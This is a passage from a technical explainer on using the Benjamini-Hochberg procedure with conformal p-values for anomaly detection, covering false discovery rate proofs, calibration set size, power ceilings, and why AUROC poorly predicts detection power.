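| 8 | 119 | 0.60 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 155 | 0.78 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 179 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No |

The largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold is 4, so BH flags the inputs at ranks 1 through 4. This includes the input at rank 3, even though its p-value misses its own threshold. An operator who worked down the table and stopped at the first miss would flag only two inputs. Working up from the bottom and stopping at the first p-value that meets its threshold gives the correct four.

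With no correction, a threshold of 0.10 would flag five inputs. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, which only the smallest p-value meets. Holm's method also flags only that input, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.015, is above its second threshold of 0.10/9, or about 0.011.

At the same α, BH flags everything that Holm's and Hochberg's procedures flag. Their threshold at rank k is α/(m − k + 1), which equals BH's threshold at the first and last ranks and is lower in between. In a batch of 10,000, BH's threshold at rank 50 is about 50 times theirs.

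Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with a trial that compared two treatments on 15 outcomes in 421 heart-attack patients. At a level of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction and Hochberg's procedure found the same three differences, in allergic reactions and bleeding. BH also found a reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095. The gap can be wider when there are more tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of childhood lead exposure with 35 outcomes in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001). Hochberg's procedure found harm in two of the outcomes and BH found it in nine.

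The rule is older than the false discovery rate. R. J. Simes suggested it informally in 1986, and a similar suggestion dates from the 1960s. Hommel showed in 1988 that it does not control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg later proved that it controls the false discovery rate.

### Why the threshold depends on the batch

Benjamini and Hochberg also describe their procedure as a search for the best common threshold. If an operator flags every p-value at or below some fixed t, the expected number of false alarms is at most mt, because there are at most m inliers and each has at most a probability t of triggering an alarm. If R(t) is the number of inputs flagged at this threshold, then

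estimated false share = mt / R(t)

BH flags as many inputs as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α. For the worked batch, the lowest thresholds worth considering are:

| Threshold t | Inputs flagged | Upper bound on expected false alarms | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.015 | 2 | 0.15 | 7.5% |
| 0.035 | 4 | 0.35 | 8.75% |
| 0.085 | 5 | 0.85 | 17% |
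| 0.31 | 6 | 3.1 | 52% |

A fifth alarm would raise the estimate from 8.75% to 17%, so BH stops at four. Higher thresholds give even larger estimates.

The same p-value can therefore trigger an alarm in one batch but not in another. Suppose the input at 0.015 and one of the inputs at 0.035 had p-values of 0.50 instead. The other input at 0.035 would move up to rank 2, where the threshold is 0.02, and BH would flag only the input at 0.005. Depending on the batch, BH can be as strict as Bonferroni, with a threshold of α/m, or as lenient as no correction, with a threshold of α.

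Planting known anomalies in traffic to measure power can change which real inputs BH flags. If an operator added 30 planted anomalies with p-values of 0.005 to the worked batch, the input at 0.085 would rank 35th of 40. Its threshold would be 0.0875, and BH would flag it. The false discovery rate would still be at most 10% if the planted inputs counted as true alarms, but the rate among the real inputs could be higher. The operator should therefore remove the planted inputs before deciding which real inputs to flag.

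### The proof for independent p-values

BH chooses t after seeing the p-values, so the estimate mt/R(t) alone does not prove that BH controls the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Yekutieli give a short proof for independent p-values.

If BH flags k inputs in the batch, each inlier among them adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, and unflagged inliers add nothing.

Let K be the number of inputs that BH would flag if the inlier's p-value were replaced with zero and the others were left unchanged. K depends only on the other inputs' p-values. In the real batch, BH flags the inlier exactly when its p-value is at most αK/m. When that happens, BH flags K inputs in total, because lowering a p-value that already meets the final threshold does not change the number of flags.

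If the p-values are independent, K is independent of the inlier's own p-value. When K equals k, the inlier therefore has at most an αk/m chance of triggering an alarm, and the alarm would add 1/k to the false discovery proportion. The expected addition is at most

(αk/m) × (1/k) = α/m

The number of flags cancels out. With four flags instead of one, the threshold is four times higher, but each false alarm counts only a quarter as much. Adding up the contributions of all m0 inliers gives

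FDR ≤ α × m0/m

If the p-values are also continuous, the FDR is exactly α × m0/m, however obvious the anomalies are. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that this depends on the thresholds rising in proportion to k. If the thresholds rose faster, more obvious anomalies would raise the FDR.

### The problem of a shared calibration set

The proof assumes that K is independent of the inlier's p-value. This assumption fails for conformal p-values because all the p-values in a batch are computed using the same calibration set, so one inlier's p-value gives some information about the others.

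With n calibration inputs, the correlation between two inliers' p-values is only 1/(n + 2), which Bates and colleagues derived from ranks. If there are no ties among the scores of the two inliers and the calibration inputs, every ordering of these n + 2 scores is equally likely. Counting the orderings shows that the two p-values are distributed as if the second were a copy of the first with probability 1/(n + 2) and an independent draw otherwise. With 199 calibration inputs, two inliers have the same p-value about 1% of the time, compared with 0.5% under independence.

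Even such a weak dependence can invalidate a statistical method. Fisher's combination test is a standard way to test whether a batch contains any anomalies at all, without identifying them. It computes

−2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which is the correct comparison for independent p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values make the test raise too many false alarms. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. As the batch grows further relative to the calibration set, the error rate approaches 50%.

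The error arises because a large batch has so many pairs of inputs. If m = 600 and n = 199, each pair has a correlation of only 1/201, but there are about 180,000 pairs, so the variance of Fisher's sum is about four times what it would be under independence. The standard deviation doubles, which makes large sums much more common. Bates and colleagues correct the test for this extra spread, which grows with the ratio of batch size to calibration size.

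BH does not need a correction, because the dependence between conformal p-values is of a harmless kind.

### Positive regression dependence

The relevant property is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the inliers. Roughly, it means that when one inlier's p-value is higher, the whole set of p-values tends to be higher too.

The formal definition uses increasing sets. A set A of possible p-value lists is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a list that belongs to A always gives another list in A. For example, the lists for which BH flags at most three inputs form an increasing set, because raising p-values can never lead to more flags. The p-values are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing set A,

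P((p₁, …, pₘ) ∈ A | pᵢ = x) never decreases as x increases.

The condition applies only when pᵢ belongs to an inlier, so it allows many kinds of dependence among the anomalies.

Bates and colleagues note that PRDS is usually hard to verify in practice, but they proved in two steps that conformal p-values satisfy it. The steps are easiest to follow with small numbers.

Suppose three calibration inputs and one inlier from the batch have the scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, in some order. By exchangeability, any of the four scores could be the inlier's. If the inlier scores 9, its p-value is 1/4 and the calibration scores are 7, 4 and 2. If it scores 2, its p-value is 1 and the calibration scores are 9, 7 and 4. A higher p-value for the inlier therefore goes with higher calibration scores.

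Higher calibration scores in turn raise the p-values of the other inputs, because more calibration scores are at least as high as those inputs' scores. For example, another input that scores 5 has a p-value of 2/4 when the calibration scores are 7, 4 and 2, but 3/4 when they are 9, 7 and 4.

Medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have a similar structure. If the control patients happen to do unusually well, every treatment looks worse. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH is valid for one-sided comparisons of this kind when the measurements are normally distributed.

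### Why this dependence does not break BH

With dependent p-values, the proof needs one more step. Let p be the p-value of the chosen inlier, and let K again be the number of flags after replacing p with zero. The inlier's expected addition to the false discovery proportion is at most

(α/m) × [P(K = 1 | p ≤ α/m) + P(K = 2 | p ≤ 2α/m) + … + P(K = m | p ≤ α)]

If p and K are independent, the conditions make no difference and the probabilities in the brackets add up to one. Under PRDS, they add up to at most one. To see why, compare the first two terms. The event K = 1 means that the other p-values are high enough to prevent further flags, so PRDS implies that

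P(K = 1 | p ≤ α/m) ≤ P(K = 1 | p ≤ 2α/m)

The first two terms therefore add up to at most P(K ≤ 2 | p ≤ 2α/m). Adding each later term by the same reasoning shows that the full sum is at most P(K ≤ m | p ≤ α), which is one. Each inlier therefore again adds at most α/m on average.

Bates and colleagues combined this result, due to Benjamini and Yekutieli, with their proof of PRDS. BH applied to conformal p-values therefore satisfies

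FDR ≤ α × (share of inliers in the batch)

If seven of the ten inputs in the worked batch are inliers, the FDR is at most 7%. The operator doesn't know the number of inliers, so they can rely only on the 10% limit. A refinement called Storey's correction estimates the share of inliers and loosens the flagging threshold to bring the bound closer to 10%. This makes little difference when anomalies are rare, because the bound is already close to 10%. With 50 anomalies among 10,000 inputs, for example, it is 9.95%.

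The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The operator trains the detector on separate data and freezes it before scoring the calibration set and the batch.
- The calibration inputs and the inliers in the batch are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The anomalies may depend on one another, but not on the inliers or the calibration inputs.
- No two scores are tied, or the software breaks ties at random when it computes the p-values.
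- The operator chooses α before seeing the results and applies BH to the whole batch at once.

The theorem holds regardless of the detector's quality, the number of anomalies or what they look like. Its guarantee, like the validity of a single p-value, holds on average over calibration sets.

The condition on ties matters for detectors with coarse scores, such as a rule that gives each input a whole number from 0 to 10. The ordinary formula keeps each p-value valid despite ties, but Bates and colleagues' proof of PRDS uses a formula that breaks ties at random. For example, if four calibration scores tie with the input's score, the software adds a random whole number from 1 to 5 to the number of strictly higher scores, then divides by n + 1.

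Repeated inputs violate the assumption of independence. For example, a faulty client might send the same normal request 50 times. If the number of copies is unrelated to the request's score, the p-values are still PRDS and the bound still holds. But the false alarms will come in clusters, because BH flags either all 50 copies or none.

*Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of notes from MIT, describes the extreme case, in which every input is an inlier and all the p-values are identical. With α = 0.10, BH flags nothing in 90% of batches and everything in the other 10%. The FDR is exactly 10%, which meets the guarantee, but every alarm is false.

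### Counting calibration inputs instead of computing p-values

Mary and Roquain describe an equivalent form of BH that does not require p-values:

1. Sort the calibration scores and the batch scores together.
2. Set the cut-off at the lowest batch score, so that it flags the whole batch.
3. Count the V calibration inputs and the K batch inputs that score at or above the cut-off, and calculate the estimated false share, (V + 1)/(n + 1) × m/K.
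4. If the estimate is at most α, flag those K inputs and stop. Otherwise, raise the cut-off to the next batch score and repeat step 3. If no cut-off works, flag nothing.

In the worked batch, 16 calibration inputs score at or above a cut-off that flags five inputs. The estimated false share is 17/200 × 10/5, or 17%, which is too high. Only six calibration inputs score at or above the cut-off for four inputs, so the estimate falls to 7/200 × 10/4, or 8.75%. These are the same numbers as before, because (V + 1)/(n + 1) is the p-value of the lowest-scoring flagged input.

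Calibration inputs are known to be normal, so the share of them above the cut-off indicates how many inliers in the batch are probably above it too. The method is fast because its main step is sorting n + m numbers. In the galaxy search, it flagged 105 of 3.3 million candidates at α = 0.20, using 2.3 million reference values. A Bonferroni correction could not have flagged any candidates with so few reference values.

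Mary and Roquain prove the same upper bound as Bates and colleagues under a weaker assumption. The calibration inputs and the inliers need only be exchangeable as a group, and independent of the anomalies. This allows, for example, both to be drawn without replacement from a fixed pool of normal records.

They also prove a lower bound. If ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number, then

m0/(n + 1) × ⌊α(n + 1)/m⌋ ≤ FDR ≤ α × m0/m

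The two bounds are equal when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. In the worked batch, this value is 0.10 × 200/10 = 2, so the FDR is exactly 10% times the share of inliers. With 250 calibration inputs instead of 199, the value would be 2.51, and the FDR would be between 7.97% and 10% times that share. An operator who can choose the size of the calibration set can avoid unnecessary caution by making the value whole. If n + 1 is less than m/α, the lower bound is zero.

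Mary and Roquain's simulations agree with the theory. With two inliers, no anomalies and α = 0.50, the FDR was 50% at calibration sizes n = 3, 7, 11 and 15, where the formula gives whole numbers. When they left out the added one in the p-value formula, the FDR exceeded its target except at certain calibration sizes, such as these, where both versions of the formula lead to the same decisions.

Using a calibration set can be safer than knowing the exact distribution of normal scores. Mary and Roquain studied scores with a slight negative correlation, so when one score is high, the others tend to be slightly lower. BH slightly exceeded its target FDR with exact p-values. With conformal p-values, it stayed within the target because the calibration scores had the same negative correlation with the batch scores.

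### A correction for any kind of dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also provide a correction that works for valid p-values with any dependence at all. The operator runs BH as usual, but replaces α with

α / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The sum in the denominator comes from a worst-case calculation that divides the range of p-values from 0 to α into m equal slices of width α/m. An inlier whose p-value falls in the jth slice can be flagged only if BH flags at least j inputs, so it adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion. Its p-value lands in any one slice with probability about α/m, so its expected addition is at most α/m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Dividing α by this sum in advance brings the bound on the total over all m0 inliers back to α × m0/m.

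The worst case requires the number of flags to match the inlier's slice exactly every time. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces this match for a batch of inliers "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice".

The cost of the correction grows roughly with the logarithm of the batch size:

| Batch size m | Sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m | Level at which to run BH for α = 0.10 |
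|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 0.007 |

In the worked batch, the corrected procedure flags nothing. Its first threshold is 0.0034, which is below the smallest possible p-value of 0.005, and none of the later p-values meets its threshold either. Even Bonferroni does better, flagging one input.

Another way to handle the dependence is to give each input its own part of the calibration set, which makes the p-values of independent inputs independent. But with 199 calibration inputs and a batch of ten, each input in the batch would be compared against only 19 calibration inputs, so its p-value could not be below 0.05. The BH threshold reaches 0.05 only at rank 5, so BH would flag nothing or at least five inputs. Mary and Roquain found in simulations that both this method and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction have much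 less power than BH with a shared calibration set.

Neither is necessary for p-values from a single frozen detector and one calibration set if the assumptions above hold. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is more useful when no one has proved that the p-values satisfy PRDS. For example, Bates and colleagues did not study methods that train the detector several times to save data. If such a method produces valid p-values, the correction still guarantees FDR control.

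## Why does an anomaly become harder to flag in a larger batch?

BH compares each p-value with a threshold that depends on the rest of the batch, so an anomaly can lose its flag even though its score stays the same. Suppose α is 0.10 and a batch of 25 inputs contains one anomaly, with a p-value of 0.002. The threshold for a single flag is 0.10/25, or 0.004, so BH flags the anomaly. If 225 inliers join the batch, this threshold falls to 0.10/250, or 0.0004. BH now flags the anomaly only if several other inputs also have small p-values.

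Each extra inlier is another chance for a false alarm, and the lower threshold compensates for this. The extra inliers are not evidence that the anomaly is normal.

Batch size is one of three limits on power that Hennhöfer and Preisach studied. The other two are a calibration set too small to produce a low enough p-value and a detector that doesn't give the anomaly a high enough score.

### The same anomaly in different batches

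To isolate the effect of the batch, Hennhöfer and Preisach ran simulations that kept the calibration set and one anomaly fixed and changed only the other inputs. They used 2,500 calibration inputs, an α of 0.10 and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning a random anomaly scores higher than a random inlier 99% of the time.

| Batch size | Anomalies in the batch | Chance that BH flags the chosen anomaly |
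|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.745 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.447 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.699 |

In the batch of 25, BH can flag the anomaly even if no other p-value is small, as long as at most nine of the 2,500 calibration scores are at least as high as the anomaly's score. In the batch of 250 with one anomaly, the anomaly must score higher than all 2,500 calibration inputs, because the second-smallest possible p-value, 2/2,501, is above the threshold of 0.0004.

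Replacing nine inliers with anomalies recovers most of the lost chance of flagging an anomaly. If BH flags all ten anomalies, the threshold is 0.10 × 10/250, which is 0.004 again. The chance stays slightly below 0.745 because the detector usually misses some of the ten, which lowers the threshold. With seven flags, for example, it is only 0.0028.

Hennhöfer and Preisach found the same pattern in eight public data sets, using 2,000 calibration inputs and one anomaly per batch. They tested the detectors Isolation Forest, iNNE (which isolates points using their nearest neighbours) and HBOS (which uses histograms to find rare feature values).

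| Detector | Median chance of a flag, batch of 10 | Median chance of a flag, batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| iNNE | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Adding an inlier can occasionally help an anomaly get flagged, because an inlier with a small p-value moves the anomaly to a higher rank, where the threshold is looser. But the median chance of gaining a flag this way was below 0.001.

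### A fixed number of anomalies or a fixed share

If BH flags exactly the m1 anomalies in a batch of m inputs, its threshold is α × m1/m. As the batch grows, this threshold shrinks if the number of anomalies is fixed, but stays the same if their share of the batch is fixed.

In the normal-distribution example from the discussion of Bonferroni, inlier scores average 0, anomaly scores average 3, α is 0.05, and the operator knows both distributions. With BH, a single anomaly has about a 0.32 chance of being flagged in a batch of 200, but only 0.08 in a batch of 10,000, the same as with Bonferroni. If the batch of 10,000 contains 50 anomalies, which is still one in 200, each has about a 0.19 chance of being flagged. BH then catches about nine of the 50, compared with four for Bonferroni.

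The detector still loses some power as the batch grows from 200 to 10,000 inputs, because it misses most of the 50 anomalies and only flagged inputs raise the threshold. But once a batch has many anomalies, further growth has little effect on power. For the same score distributions with 2% anomalies and an α of 0.10, Hennhöfer and Preisach found a power of 0.475 in batches of 1,000, and their formula for very large batches gives 0.469.

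Benjamini and Hochberg saw a similar pattern in their original simulations, which covered 4 to 64 tests with fixed shares of real effects. Every method lost power as the number of tests grew. BH lost relatively little, except when most of the real effects were weak.

The effect of a larger batch therefore depends on why it is larger. Merging a week of traffic into one batch adds anomalies along with inliers, so power may change little, but a surge of ordinary traffic adds only inliers, which makes the existing anomalies harder to flag.

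Splitting a batch can raise power, but it can also increase the share of alarms that are false. Suppose an operator divides the batch of 250 that contains one anomaly into ten batches of 25. The chance of flagging the anomaly rises from 0.447 to 0.745. However, each of the nine batches without anomalies has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, so more than half of all alarms are false.

### Which inputs belong together

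Two batches of the same size can also give different results, depending on which inputs the operator groups together. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) analysed brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, with one test at each of 15,443 locations. With α at 0.10, BH flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the two halves separately, BH flagged 281 locations in the front half and none in the back.

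Nearly all the high scores were in the front half. In the combined analysis, the back half mostly added tests without effects, which made the threshold stricter for the front half. The nine locations in the back half passed only because the many flags in the front half made the threshold more lenient for them.

In Efron's data, scores of every size were higher in one region towards the front than elsewhere, which could have been a real difference or a bias in the scanner. When Efron compared 1,956 locations there with a null distribution estimated from the same region, none stood out. In input screening, a group of inputs with unusual scores overall may need its own calibration set as well as its own batch.

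Efron argues that analyzing groups separately does little to weaken control of the false discovery rate. But Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that the operator has to choose the groups before seeing the p-values. An operator who tried several groupings and kept the one with the most flags would no longer have a guarantee on the false discovery rate.

### The minimum number of flags

With n calibration inputs, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). BH can flag k inputs only if the threshold at rank k is at least that high:

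1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m

Solving for k gives

k ≥ m / (α(n + 1))

The right-hand side, rounded up, is the minimum number of flags. BH flags at least this many inputs or none at all.

If the calibration set and the batch both have 1,000 inputs and α is 0.10, the minimum is 1,000/100.1, which rounds up to 10. Suppose the detector gives every anomaly a higher score than any inlier. If the batch has ten anomalies, they all get the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, and BH flags them all, so power is 1.

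If there are only five anomalies, BH needs five more inputs with equally small p-values, so five inliers must also outscore the whole calibration set. Because the 1,000 calibration inputs and the 995 inliers come from the same distribution, the chance that the five highest scores among them all belong to inliers in the batch is about (995/1,995)⁵, or 0.031. Hennhöfer and Preisach prove that no detector can have power above this probability. When BH does flag the anomalies, at least half of the alarms are false.

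They calculate this upper limit, the power ceiling, for other calibration sizes too. With five anomalies in a batch of 1,000 and an α of 0.10, the results are:

| Calibration inputs | Minimum number of flags | Power of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.031 |
| 1,100 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 1,750 | 6 | 0.363 |
| 1,998 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 1,999 | 5 | 1 |

Adding calibration inputs slightly lowers the ceiling when the minimum number of flags stays the same, because inliers then have more calibration scores to beat. The ceiling jumps to 1 when the minimum falls to the number of anomalies. This happens when

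n + 1 ≥ m / (α × m1)

The number of calibration inputs BH needs depends on the share of anomalies in the batch, not on the batch size itself. With 50 anomalies among 10,000 inputs and an α of 0.05, BH needs 3,999 calibration inputs to reach a ceiling of 1, while Bonferroni needs 199,999 before it can flag anything.

Mary and Roquain studied how many calibration inputs BH needs to have about as much power as it would with the exact distribution of normal scores. Their rule of thumb is m/(αk), where k is the number of anomalies that BH would typically detect with the exact distribution. They tested it in simulations with batches of 1,000 and an α of 0.20. The rule predicted about 20 calibration inputs when half the batch was anomalous and about 625 when there were ten anomalies, and the results matched both predictions.

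The same formula explains why the galaxy search worked with fewer reference values than candidates. BH had to flag at least eight candidates to flag any, and it flagged 105. With only one or two detectable galaxies, the search would probably have found nothing.

Mary and Roquain also proved that no procedure can remove this limit in general. When the calibration set is much smaller than the batch, any procedure that reliably controls the false discovery rate will, for some score distributions, have less power than BH with the exact distribution.

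### Calibration sets of the same size

Because real detectors are imperfect, BH can miss most anomalies even when the power ceiling is 1. In one simulation, Hennhöfer and Preisach used 2,500 calibration inputs, batches of 1,000 with five anomalies, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.99. BH had to flag at least four inputs to flag any, and the five anomalies could meet that minimum without any inliers. Power was only 0.180, compared with 0.445 when BH used the exact score distribution.

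Power also varies between calibration sets of the same size. Hennhöfer and Preisach generated 400 calibration sets of 1,000 inputs each and tested every set on 512 batches of 1,000. With the same detector and an α of 0.10, the averages were:

| Anomalies per batch | Power | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of catching at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
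| 20 | 0.431 | 0.683 | 0.637 |

With ten anomalies, BH has to flag at least ten inputs if it flags any, so it catches either most of the anomalies or none. It catches none in about 87% of batches.

With 20 anomalies, power averaged 0.431 but varied widely between calibration sets. It was at least 0.705 for the best tenth of sets and at most 0.096 for the worst tenth. Almost none of this spread came from the limited number of test batches.

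The differences arise because BH relies on the highest calibration scores. In this example, if BH flags between 10 and 19 inputs, each of them must outscore all 1,000 calibration inputs. If it flags between 20 and 29, at most one calibration input may score as high as the lowest-scoring flagged input. One or two unusually high calibration scores can therefore prevent flags in every batch that the team compares with that set.

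### Why AUROC is a poor guide to power

AUROC can also be defined as the average share of anomalies that a detector catches across all per-input false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Its performance at a rate of 50% therefore counts as much as its performance at 0.5%. BH operates only at the strict end of this range. For example, if 5% of inputs are anomalies and α is 0.10, the threshold for flagging exactly the anomalies is 0.005, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

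Hennhöfer and Preisach demonstrated this with pairs of simulated detectors. In one pair, both had an AUROC of 0.9. Detector A gives nearly all anomalies fairly high scores but few extreme ones. Detector B gives many anomalies extreme scores but ranks some of them among ordinary inliers. Their score distributions imply these detection rates:

| Per-input false-alarm rate | Anomalies caught by A | Anomalies caught by B |
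|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 55.5% |
| 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 20% | 87% | 84% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 93% |

In batches of 1,000 with 50 anomalies, 1,000 calibration inputs and an α of 0.10, BH had a power of 0.0002 with detector A and 0.495 with detector B. Using the exact score distribution instead of the calibration set gave similar powers of 0.001 and 0.523, so the calibration set did not cause the difference. A third detector had a power of 0.096. Its AUROC was only 0.8, but it gave extreme scores to more anomalies than A did.

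Other common measures can be even more misleading. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, also reports the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of anomalies. That rate is 28% for detector A and 63% for detector B, so A looks much better. A team that used this measure to choose a detector for BH would pick A, which catches almost nothing when used with BH.

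A threshold that catches nearly all anomalies often raises too many false alarms to be useful. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of detectors for surveillance video, calculated how many false alarms the detectors would raise if set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. The median was about 31,931 an hour, or 89% of all frames at ten frames per second. Even when the training and test footage came from the same data set, the median was 26,406 an hour.

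### How strong the evidence has to be

For large batches, a short calculation gives the detection rate that BH requires. Let π be the share of anomalies, t a p-value threshold and d the share of anomalies with p-values at or below t. The share of all inputs at or below t is then about (1 − π)t + πd. BH can use this threshold if t is at most α times that share, which is equivalent to

d/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π

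The ratio d/t is the rate at which anomalies pass the threshold divided by the rate at which inliers do. If α is 0.10 and 5% of inputs are anomalies, d/t must be at least 181. The minimum rises to 901 if 1% of inputs are anomalies and 1,801 if 0.5% are.

Detector B reaches a ratio of 181 at a threshold of about 0.0029, where it catches 52% of anomalies. This agrees with its simulated power of 0.523. With detector A, an anomaly is never more than nine times as likely as an inlier to pass the threshold, so no threshold is strict enough to reach a ratio of 181.

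*On the performance of FDR control* (Chi, 2007) shows that detectors like A have a critical value of α if the ratio d/t has an upper limit. As the batch grows and the share of anomalies stays fixed, power settles at a positive level if α is above this value. When α is below it, power falls towards zero, and the number of anomalies that BH catches stays bounded even though the batch contains more and more of them.

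For detector A with 5% anomalies, Chi's formula gives a critical α of 0.71. At an α of 0.10, BH flags something in only about 14% of large batches, and on average 68% of the alarms in those batches are false. The false discovery rate is still below 10% because the other 86% of batches have no alarms and count as zero in the average. Lowering α further would make alarms rarer without making them more reliable.

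There is no critical value if d/t can grow without limit, as it does for the normal distributions used earlier. Chi shows that t-tests, which are common in scientific studies, have a critical value.

### Results on real data

Hennhöfer and Preisach also applied the three detectors to the eight data sets in batches of 100 with five anomalies and an α of 0.10. For each data set, they measured AUROC and tail recall, the share of anomalies that score above 99.5% of inliers. This cut-off leaves 0.5% of inliers above it, which matches the threshold for flagging exactly the five anomalies (0.10 × 5/100 = 0.005). The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each data set.

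| Data set | AUROC | Tail recall | Power, 100 calibration inputs | Power, 250 | Power, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.008 | 0.722 | 0.958 |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 0.359 | 0.004 | 0.102 | 0.250 |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 0.206 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Annthyroid | 0.939 | 0.252 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.121 |
| Mammography | 0.884 | 0.178 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 0.423 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.335 |
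| Magic Gamma | 0.779 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.134 |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

With 100 calibration inputs, the minimum is ten flags and power can be at most 0.026, however good the detector is. With 250, the minimum falls to four flags and the power ceiling rises to 1. Power rose to between 0.72 and 0.93 for the three detectors on Shuttle, where tail recall exceeded 0.95, but stayed at or below 0.118 for every other combination of data set and detector.

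With 2,000 calibration inputs, the detector was usually the main limit on power, which was below 0.15 for 17 of the 24 combinations. Increasing the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 inputs changed power by at most 0.033, whereas replacing HBOS with iNNE on PageBlocks raised it from 0.032 to 0.250.

AUROC did not identify the weak combinations. Its rank correlation with power was 0.43, compared with 0.92 for tail recall. The detector for Pendigits had a much higher AUROC than the one for Satellite, but only an eighth of the power.

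The 0.92 figure probably overstates how well a team could predict power in deployment. Hennhöfer and Preisach measured tail recall on anomalies from the same data sets as those in the test batches, and new anomalies may be of a different kind. They also chose data sets on which the detectors had at least some success, so the low power is not due to deliberately hard cases.

### Checks before deployment

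A team without labelled anomalies can still rule out designs that cannot work if it has the calibration set size, the batch size, α and a rough guess at the number of anomalies per batch.

1. Calculate the minimum number of flags, m/(α(n + 1)), rounded up. If it is larger than the batch, BH can never flag anything.
2. Compare the minimum with the expected number of anomalies. If there are at least as many anomalies as the minimum, the power ceiling is 1.
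3. If there are fewer, calculate the ceiling by simulation. Draw random numbers for the calibration inputs and the inliers, give every anomaly a higher score than all of them, apply BH and record how often it flags anything. This works before the team has a detector, because the ceiling is the same for all detectors.

Suppose a team expects four anomalies in a daily batch of 2,000 and has 999 calibration inputs. With an α of 0.10, BH must flag at least 20 inputs to flag any. To flag the anomalies, it would therefore normally need 16 inliers to outscore the whole calibration set, which caps the probability of flagging them at about 0.0015. The team could raise that cap to 1 by collecting 4,999 calibration inputs, or 2,499 if it accepts an α of 0.20. Without either change, splitting the day into four equal batches with one anomaly each would not be enough, because BH would need five flags in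 each batch.

A team with labelled anomalies can also test the detector. The simplest measure is tail recall at a false-alarm rate of α times the expected share of anomalies. Measuring it takes a lot of data when anomalies are rare. In the example above, the relevant rate is 0.02%, so only about ten of 50,000 held-out inliers would score above the cut-off. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few labelled anomalies. If 10 of 50 score above the cut-off, tail recall is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%.

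A full rehearsal on labelled data, like the one Hennhöfer and colleagues ran on the Shuttle data, is more informative if the batches contain realistic numbers of anomalies. The team should repeat it with many random calibration sets and look at the results for each set as well as the average, since the set it deploys may perform worse than average.

If power is too low, the team can repeat the rehearsal with a larger calibration set, then separately with a different detector, to see which helps. The results apply only to anomalies like the labelled ones, and Hennhöfer and Preisach caution that anomalies in deployment may differ. The power ceiling applies to every kind of anomaly, so a design that fails the label-free checks will fail for all of them.

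## Which methods flag more anomalies at the same false discovery rate?

BH with a single split calibrates on only part of the normal data. It also doesn't use what the batch could reveal about the anomalies, or any known anomalies, timestamps or groupings. A team that needs more power can try methods that use this information, but most of them flag more anomalies in some conditions and fewer in others.

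### Estimating the share of inliers

Because BH holds the FDR at α times the share of inliers, an operator with an α of 0.10 could run it at 0.20 if half the batch were anomalous. Storey's correction estimates the share of inliers from the large p-values. Inliers' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a fraction 1 − λ of them lie at or above a cut-off λ, while few anomalies do. The estimate is

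estimated share = (1 + number of p-values ≥ λ) / (m(1 − λ))

and the operator runs BH at α divided by this estimate.

In the worked batch of ten, three p-values are above λ = 0.5, so the estimate is 4/5 and BH runs at level 0.125. This raises the threshold at rank 5 from 0.05 to 0.0625. The fifth-smallest p-value, 0.085, is still above that threshold, so BH flags the same four inputs.

The correction gains almost nothing when anomalies are rare, and the estimate is noisy. With 50 anomalies among 10,000 inputs, 3,999 calibration inputs and λ = 0.5, the estimate would exceed 100% in about 40% of batches, making the procedure slightly stricter than ordinary BH in those batches.

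Bates and colleagues point out that the correction can break FDR control even when the p-values satisfy PRDS, the positive dependence that keeps BH valid. Suppose a batch contains 100 inliers that all have the same p-value, α is 0.10 and λ is 0.5. In half of all such batches, the common p-value is below 0.5, so no p-value reaches λ and the estimated share of inliers is 1/50. BH then runs at a level of 0.10 / (1/50) = 5 and flags everything. The FDR is 50%, compared with 10% for ordinary BH.

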